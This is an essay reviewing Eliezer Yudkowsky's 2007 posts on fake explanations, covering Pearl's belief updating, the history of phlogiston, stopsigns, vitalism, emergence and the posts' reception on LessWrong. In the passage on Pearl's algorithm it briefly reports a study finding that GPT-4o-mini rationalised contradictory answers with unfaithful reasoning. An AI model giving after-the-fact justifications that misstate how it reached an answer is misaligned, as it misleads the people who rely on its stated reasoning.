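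Suppose the chance of rain is 20%, and someone gets an unreliable report of a wet pavement, with a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds of rain rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. Rain is now more likely, so a wet pavement is more likely too. If the person counts this as new evidence of rain, with the same ratio, the probability rises to 80%, and another round takes it to 94%, all from a single weak report.

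The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to prevent this, and illustrated his method with soldiers counting themselves in a line. A soldier with one neighbour in front and one behind can see three people, including himself. If he asks the man behind, who also sees three, and adds the two numbers, he gets six, having counted some soldiers twice. In Pearl's method, the soldier at the front says "one" to the man behind him, who says "two" to the next, and so on, while a separate count moves forward from the back. Each soldier adds the two numbers he hears, plus one for himself, but doesn't pass on the total, so no one is counted twice. In a line of five, the second soldier hears "one" from the front and "three" from behind, adds himself and gets five.

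In Pearl's method for updating beliefs, forward messages go from a cause to its expected effects, and backward messages go from an observed effect to its possible causes. Seeing that fire is hot can send a backward message that shapes a theory of fire, but the heat then doesn't count as a successful prediction of that theory. Yudkowsky argues that people confuse the two kinds of message, so a theory they have fitted to the facts seems to have predicted them.

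Yudkowsky describes hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning of it, as a nontechnical name for this confusion. In an experiment, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who had been told how it ended generally gave that ending a higher probability than people who hadn't, even though he asked them to judge as if they didn't know. This shows that knowing an outcome affects people's estimates of what they would have predicted. Yudkowsky's interpretation is that the cause is a mix-up between two kinds of message, which the experiment does not show.

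Yudkowsky adds that "a properly designed AI would notice the problem instantly", just through correct bookkeeping. One commenter thought "properly" made this true by definition. Another pointed out that Pearl's algorithm works only for networks shaped like trees, where evidence cannot return by a second route. Language models, which Yudkowsky was not describing, can justify opposite conclusions after the fact. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini rationalised contradictory answers in about 13% of cases when asked separately whether X was greater than Y and whether Y was greater than X.

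Yudkowsky's remedy is to predict tomorrow's facts instead of yesterday's. A commenter wondered whether the theory of evolution would then count as fake, since it mostly explains the past. Others replied that a theory needs to predict observations, which can be about the past. For example, a biologist's prediction about which fossils a rock layer will contain could be wrong, even though the fossils are old.

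### Was phlogiston a fake explanation?

The main example in "Fake Causality" is phlogiston, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from things when they burned. Yudkowsky writes that nobody used the theory to predict the outcome of a reaction, and that it did not even rule any outcome out. Antoine Lavoisier, the French chemist whose oxygen theory replaced it, had made almost the same complaint, calling phlogiston a "veritable Proteus", after the shape-changing god, because its properties changed to fit whatever needed explaining.

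The historical record does not support Yudkowsky's version. Hasok Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010) describes a successful prediction that the English chemist Joseph Priestley made in 1783. Priestley thought that "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, was phlogiston. A metal's calx, the powder left after it burns or rusts, was supposed to be metal that had lost its phlogiston, so he expected calx heated in inflammable air to absorb the gas and become metal again. He heated lead calx in the gas with a large burning lens, and it turned back into lead. Lavoisier later explained that the hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the calx to form water.

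The theory also ruled things out. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017), in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791*, report that under the theory of Georg Stahl, the German physician who named phlogiston, a calx could become metal again only if another substance supplied the phlogiston. Chemists already knew that mercury calx turned back into mercury when heated with nothing added, so the theory conflicted with a known fact and couldn't explain everything.

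Blumenthal and Ladyman partly support Yudkowsky. They report that Stahl had several different explanations of why metals gain weight when they turn to calx, and that no experiment at the time could directly confirm or refute the existence of phlogiston. But in their account, the later phlogiston theories failed because of specific internal problems, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that these theories could explain everything.

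Historians and philosophers still disagree about how good the phlogiston theory was. In *Philip Ball argues that phlogiston was actually a pretty good idea*, the science writer credits the theory with bringing together burning, breathing, acidity and plant growth. He calls it "so nearly right" because it was a mirror image of the oxygen theory, with burning things losing something rather than gaining it. Chang argues that it is hard to say which theory better fitted the evidence at the time. Lavoisier also relied on an unseen substance, a fluid of heat called caloric, and he wrongly believed that all acids contain oxygen.

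Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, replies that Chang treats several incompatible theories as one system and underrates chemists' reasons for abandoning them. He cites figures for France, where 45 authors had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's system by 1789, 24 more came out in favour during the 1790s, and only six continued to resist. But his criticism doesn't support Yudkowsky's example, because it includes the case of Richard Kirwan, an Irish chemist whose phlogiston theory required inflammable air and oxygen to form "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide, under some conditions. Kirwan gave up the theory in 1791, mainly because he knew of no clear experiment that showed this happening.

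Phlogiston is therefore a bad example, but Yudkowsky's general point doesn't depend on it. Whether an explanation is fake depends on what a person does with it. The student beside the radiator still learns nothing from saying "heat conduction", even though the theory is correct, and Priestley made a successful prediction using a mistaken theory. Yudkowsky also suggests that a whole scientific community can hold an empty theory for a long time without noticing, but he would need another example to support that.

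### Semantic stopsigns

Some answers do harm by ending a conversation. In *Semantic Stopsigns*, Yudkowsky (2007) considers the question of what caused the universe. Some people answer "God", but the obvious next question is where God came from, and saying that God has no cause doesn't solve the puzzle. Following the writer Jonathan Wallace, he suggests that the word "God" works as a traffic signal to stop thinking at that point.

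Yudkowsky's political example is an acquaintance who answered every hard question about new technologies, such as whether parents should choose their children's genes, with "Liberal democracy!" If somebody had proposed leaving such decisions to Coca-Cola, the man would have asked what the company would do and how well it had handled similar problems. He didn't ask either question about democracy. Commenters found the example unfair, because liberal democracy has a better record than its rivals. That is a good reason to choose it, but anyone who gives that reason has already asked how well democracy has handled past problems, which the acquaintance did not do.

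Yudkowsky warns readers against dismissing ideas they dislike as stopsigns. A word is a stopsign only for a particular person who fails to consider the obvious next question, and strong feelings about the word don't make it one. He admits that "intelligence" was once a stopsign for him. By this standard, "God" is not a stopsign for the many theologians who have asked what caused God and argued, rightly or wrongly, that a necessary being needs no cause. One commenter wanted to replace "failure" with "refusal" in Yudkowsky's definition, since nobody has time to pursue every question.

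Psychologists have tested whether people feel less need for explanation in religion than in science. *Science demands explanation, religion tolerates mystery* (Liquin, Metz and Lombrozo, 2020) compared "why" questions about scientific claims (such as that the Earth goes around the Sun) with "why" questions about religious claims (such as that there is a God). In the first study, participants judged that the scientific questions needed an explanation more, and that "it's a mystery" was a less acceptable answer to them. Religious believers and non-believers both showed this pattern. People might feel less need to explain claims they doubt, but the difference remained in a second study that controlled for how confident participants were that each claim was true.

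This fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that people accept religious answers too easily. However, a third study linked the difference to other beliefs, including whether people can understand an explanation and whether they ought to look for one. Someone who thinks God's origin is beyond human understanding may have considered the next question and decided that nobody can answer it. Liquin and colleagues' ratings can't distinguish this person from someone who never thought to ask.

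### Vitalism and the signs of a mysterious answer

Yudkowsky's *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, which gave the series its name, is about vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force absent from other matter. He quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin, who wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Yudkowsky thinks Kelvin enjoyed not knowing. He argues that mystery is a fact about a person's knowledge, never about the thing itself, so anyone who gives an answer that is still mysterious has confused the map with the territory.

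Yudkowsky lists four signs of a mysterious answer. It stops curiosity without telling anyone what to expect. It names a substance or force but describes no mechanism. Its supporters are proud that ordinary science can't explain the phenomenon. The phenomenon is as mysterious after the answer as it was before.

The first of these signs, that the explanation predicts nothing, is the most reliable. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity had no moving parts, since he could not say why masses attract one another, yet it predicted the motions of the planets. Supporters' pride is a less reliable sign because people can be insufferably proud of a theory that is correct.

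Vitalism doesn't fit the list perfectly. Commenters pointed out that by writing "hitherto", Kelvin left room for later inquiry. They also noticed that Yudkowsky calls the chemist Friedrich Wöhler's synthesis of urea, a component of urine, a major blow to vitalism. No experiment could count against a theory that fits every observation, but vitalists had wrongly expected that ordinary chemistry couldn't make the substances of living bodies. Someone replying in the thread conceded the point, but said that a mysterious theory may forbid only the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation.

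In the passage Yudkowsky quotes, Kelvin also made the more specific claim that the animal body probably does not work as a heat engine. He was right, because a heat engine needs a difference in temperature, and muscles use chemical energy directly at a nearly uniform temperature.

A purer example is the doctor in Molière's play who explains that a drug puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive potency". Even this answer rules something out, since it implies that the drug causes the sleep and the patient's faith in doctors does not, but it doesn't explain how the drug works. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018), people prefer explanations that include an empty label of this kind.

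### Emergence

In "The Futility of Emergence", also from August 2007, Yudkowsky presents "emergence" as a modern equivalent of phlogiston and vitalism. The term means that the behaviour of a whole arises from the interactions of many simpler parts. He says this is literally true of everything larger than a quark, so calling intelligence emergent is as informative as saying that it isn't a quark. He suggests deleting the word to see what is lost. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing", and he thinks the two sentences convey the same knowledge. He accepts the phrase "emerges from" if the speaker describes the specific process involved.

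The best defence of the word "emergence" gives it a narrower meaning. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a feature of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. His examples come from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. A square of four live cells never changes, which is easy to prove from the rules. The R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into stable and repeating shapes. People learned this by running the rules, and nobody knows a shortcut.

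In this sense, not everything larger than a quark is emergent. The weight of a heap of sand is not, because one can add up the weights of the grains. Somebody can also disprove a claim of emergence by finding a formula that makes the simulation unnecessary. Deleting the word would remove the useful advice to simulate the whole system rather than expect a quick calculation from its parts.

Bedau's definition shows that "emergent" can have a meaning, but it doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's complaint about how people use the word. Someone who calls intelligence emergent in Bedau's sense says that it is hard to derive from the behaviour of neurons, but doesn't explain how neurons produce it. By Yudkowsky's rule about stopsigns, the word does no harm if the speaker goes on to ask which interactions matter and what would happen if they changed.

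## How the posts were received

Yudkowsky published the posts on a blog with open comments, and the first readers replied within hours. Many of the objections described above, including the comparison with verificationism and the defence of Earl Warren, come from those 2007 comments. 3 Quarks Daily, a website that collects writing on science and culture, reposted "Fake Causality".

Some people disliked the blog's tone. In August 2007 a commenter on Econlib wrote that overcoming bias takes humility, and that some of the most prominent people on Overcoming Bias lacked it and were proud of that. Another commenter thought the dispute was really about the blog dismissing one man's case for psychic powers, and that believing in those was hardly humble. A few days later Perry Metzger wrote on Econlib that he was "less than impressed" with the blog. These complaints were about Overcoming Bias in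 general, but critics have called Yudkowsky's writing arrogant ever since.

The scores now shown beside the posts don't measure how they were first received, because users of LessWrong, which now hosts the posts, have been voting on them since Yudkowsky opened the site in 2009. "Making Beliefs Pay Rent", for example, has more than 500 points.

### Use on LessWrong

The LessWrong wiki calls *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* "probably the most important core sequence in Less Wrong". When readers went through the old posts again in 2011, one wrote in the rerun of *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* that the post kept coming to mind during a macroeconomics course. The reader was bothered that economists could plausibly explain several different outcomes from the same starting point.

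*Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* is still a common place to start. Many later pages link to it, including the site's May 2023 guide for new users and three meeting announcements from a reading group at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley (the 4th meeting in October 2024, the 41st in July 2025 and the 66th in January 2026). One plan for a local meetup turns the essay into an exercise in which people go over the text, name some beliefs they hold, and say exactly which experiences each belief leads them to expect.

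LessWrong's user surveys give some idea of how many people have read the posts. In 2011, 253 of 1,090 respondents (23%) said they had read almost all of the Sequences. The figure was 211 of 552 (38%) in *2023 Survey Results* (2024) and 111 of 270 (41%) in the 2024 survey. The share may have risen only because casual users stopped filling in the survey, which had 3,083 respondents in 2016 and 279 in 2024.

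The 2023 survey also included a question about which lesson people had absorbed most and used most often. "Making Beliefs Pay Rent" tied for first with noticing one's own confusion, the subject of "Your Strength as a Rationalist". Each got 14 mentions, compared with five for conservation of expected evidence and three for belief in belief. The numbers are small because people had to write in an answer and most didn't.

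### Where the ideas came from

In a LessWrong discussion in 2011, Yudkowsky named Charles Sanders Peirce as an influence on the rent rule and Alfred Korzybski as an influence on his view of language. Peirce, an American philosopher, argued in 1878 that our idea of a thing's practical effects is our whole idea of the thing. Korzybski, a Polish-American writer, coined the phrase "the map is not the territory". One reader thought that S. I. Hayakawa, who popularised Korzybski's ideas, had influenced Yudkowsky more than Peirce had.

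For his theory of truth, Yudkowsky cited the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. He disagreed with Peirce and the positivists on this point, as his example of the unseen photon shows.

Critics have said that LessWrong and the Sequences present old philosophy under new names. *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language* (Reason, 2021) collects some of their remarks from Twitter. One critic called LessWrong the top site for repackaging old concepts in the language of computer science. Another called the Sequences a poor revival of mid-twentieth-century analytic philosophy. According to Reason, such critics are mostly graduate students, and few well-known philosophers have taken notice.

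In 2020 Reason offered money to anyone who could find clear precedents in mainstream philosophy for ideas that Yudkowsky or the blogger Scott Alexander had presented as their own. Reason then gave up on a full comparison because it would have taken years, Yudkowsky had already cited many of his sources, and people disagree about when extending an old idea counts as an advance. Reason was writing mainly about Yudkowsky's 2008 posts on words, but the same difficulties apply to the 2007 posts. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, had already identified many of the overlaps in "Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia" (September 2012).

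David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, was friendlier. Reason quotes him as saying that philosophy sometimes advances when people work in relative isolation, which leads to mistakes and reinventions but also to new ideas. He thought it "perfectly healthy" for LessWrong's users to mostly ignore professional philosophers. But he credited the site with two contributions, in AI safety and decision theory, so his praise doesn't show that the 2007 posts were original.

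The critics are largely right that the separate ideas were not new. Peirce had already tied the meaning of an idea to its observable effects, which is the rule behind "Making Beliefs Pay Rent". Korzybski had distinguished the map from the territory, and the theorem behind conservation of expected evidence was standard. Yudkowsky combined these ideas with research on cognitive bias and turned them into questions that people could ask about their own beliefs. Because the ideas are old, other people have had time to find their weak points, though their age has no bearing on whether they are true.

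### A philosopher on the rent rule

Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, read LessWrong as a graduate student. He told Reason that it seemed like the work of smart graduate students who had decent ideas but lacked the professional vocabulary. He didn't find it out of step with academic philosophy.

Reason asked Livengood whether verificationism, in the loose form of the rent rule, was a good idea that needed a lot of qualification or a bad idea from the start. Livengood answered, "I think it's a great idea that's mostly right." He said most of its value lies in simple statements that aren't quite correct and have counterexamples. Philosophers still don't know whether the rule can be stated precisely, but he doubted this mattered much for its practical use. He thought Peirce's maxim, the positivists' various versions and the verificationism of the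 American philosopher W. V. Quine all encouraged good intellectual habits. He was much less confident in verificationism as a strict theory of meaning. He said A. J. Ayer's version was easy to refute, though nobody had refuted Rudolf Carnap's in the same way.

In 1936 the English philosopher A. J. Ayer proposed that a statement is meaningful if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation that those premises don't imply alone. But any nonsense passes this test. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, this page is white" together imply that the page is white, and neither implies it alone. Ayer tightened the definition, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that the new version also admitted almost any statement.

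The rent rule has the same gap if someone treats it as a formal test. A student could make the belief that Wulky Wilkinsen is retropositional predict something by adding the premise that retropositional authors write long books. But Yudkowsky asks what the student actually expects, and the extra premise changes nothing if the label doesn't make her expect a longer novel. This supports Livengood's view that the rule is more useful as a habit than as a theory.

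### Amendments

Livengood was also "mostly a fan" of the map metaphor, but cautioned that making the map sometimes makes the territory. For example, a banknote is money only because people treat it as money. He suggested that gender, race and mathematical objects might be more controversial examples.

Yudkowsky's shepherd can't produce a sheep by adding a pebble, but if enough of a bank's customers believe that it will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A forecaster can handle this by treating the customers' beliefs as part of the territory, but a customer deciding what to do has some influence over the outcome.

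Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops, took up a related problem in "Believing In" (February 2024). She distinguishes believing that something is true from believing in something, such as a project or a person, which is closer to choosing to invest in it. Suppose a woman says she believes in her new company but privately gives it a 20% chance of success. By the standard of "Belief in Belief", she seems to profess something she doesn't anticipate. By Salamon's distinction, she may only be saying that she will work hard for the company, which is reasonable if success would be valuable enough.

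This improves on the 2007 posts, which barely discuss commitments. It also gives people a new excuse, since anyone who makes a bad prediction can claim to have been expressing support. Asking the founder for her odds would settle whether she was predicting or expressing support. If she says 20%, she has separated her support from her prediction. If she says 90% because anything less would feel disloyal, Yudkowsky's criticism still applies to her.

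A commenter on the 2011 rerun suggested that a belief can also "pay rent" by keeping a theory simple, much as in Yudkowsky's photon argument, but worried that this standard might be too loose. Users were still linking to the essay in posts such as "Models vs beliefs" (September 2025) and "The map of the map is not the map" (February 2026).

### Yudkowsky's own criticism

In the preface to the 2015 book, Yudkowsky listed five large mistakes in his blog posts. The largest was explaining the theory without seeing that the hard part was working out how to practise it. The second was choosing big, abstract problems as examples, although everyday ones are easier to practise on. He also thought he had written too much about rational belief and too little about rational action, and should have organised the posts better.

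The fifth mistake was rudeness. Yudkowsky had called ideas stupid when they seemed stupid to him, partly because he thought it might be useful for some people to show open contempt for beliefs such as homeopathy. In 2015 he still thought this had helped some readers, but he worried more about building communities that routinely mock outsiders. One reader replied that they had been unable to recommend the posts to Christian friends because of the hostility to religion in them.

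Yudkowsky didn't withdraw any of the posts' main claims. Readers noticed the lack of practice material in the posts before he admitted it, and one posted a set of exercises for "Making Beliefs Pay Rent" in April 2011.

### The charge of overconfidence

Other critics have argued that Yudkowsky breaks his own rules. The writer Topher Hallquist accused him of being far too sure about quantum mechanics, philosophy, nutrition and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them). Scott Alexander defended Yudkowsky in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* and showed that several of the accusations were unfair. Hallquist had complained that Yudkowsky didn't send readers to other views of quantum mechanics, but the first post of that series warned that many physicists disagreed with him, and in a comment he told readers to check a textbook or ask a physicist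 they trusted. Hallquist had also written that Yudkowsky was sure cryonics would work, but Yudkowsky had said its success depended on a chain of at least three uncertain steps.

Alexander nevertheless agreed that Yudkowsky is often overconfident, and had told him so. Yudkowsky answered with an essay arguing that people who understand probability keep track of their uncertainty privately and needn't worry much about displaying it, but Alexander wasn't persuaded. The argument also fits badly with Yudkowsky's own view that honest reports are evidence, since a report is less useful if listeners can't tell how sure the speaker is.

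A 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum repeated the charge with new examples. One came from a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that "epiphenomenalism" is the standard term for the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical. The essay pointed out that the term refers to the narrower view that consciousness has no physical effects, and that the encyclopedia article Yudkowsky had cited distinguishes the two views. Yudkowsky replied that the essay misrepresented his argument and opened with personal attacks before supporting them. A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness thought the mistake was real but subtle, and agreed that Yudkowsky was much too confident.

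None of these disputes is about the 2007 posts, although the posts' confident and mistaken history of phlogiston shows the same fault. An author's lapses don't refute his advice, but they do suggest that knowing the rules well is not enough to make someone follow them.

### Whether reading the posts helps

Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of whether reading the posts improves reasoning. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either the posts or something else, then compare how well the two groups make forecasts or weigh evidence.

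The closest thing is an informal analysis by the organiser of LessWrong's recent surveys. He took a handful of questions with clear answers from the 2023 survey, such as whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024 and how much a Mars rover weighed. He calculated a Brier score for each of the 80 people who answered all of them. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities someone gave and what happened. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

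The 35 people who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212. The figures imply an average of 0.214 for the other 45. The gap of 0.002 is far too small to distinguish from chance, given a standard deviation of 0.075 in individual scores. With so few people and questions, the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even a large gap would have been hard to interpret, because people who choose to read thousands of pages about reasoning probably differ from those who don't, as the organiser acknowledged.

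In the 2024 survey, 53% of the users who answered said they were very comfortable with noticing their own confusion, and 6% said they were not comfortable with it at all. These are self-ratings, and people who fail to notice their confusion wouldn't know to report it. In the Brier analysis, the best forecaster had read less than a quarter of the Sequences, and the worst had read all or nearly all of them.
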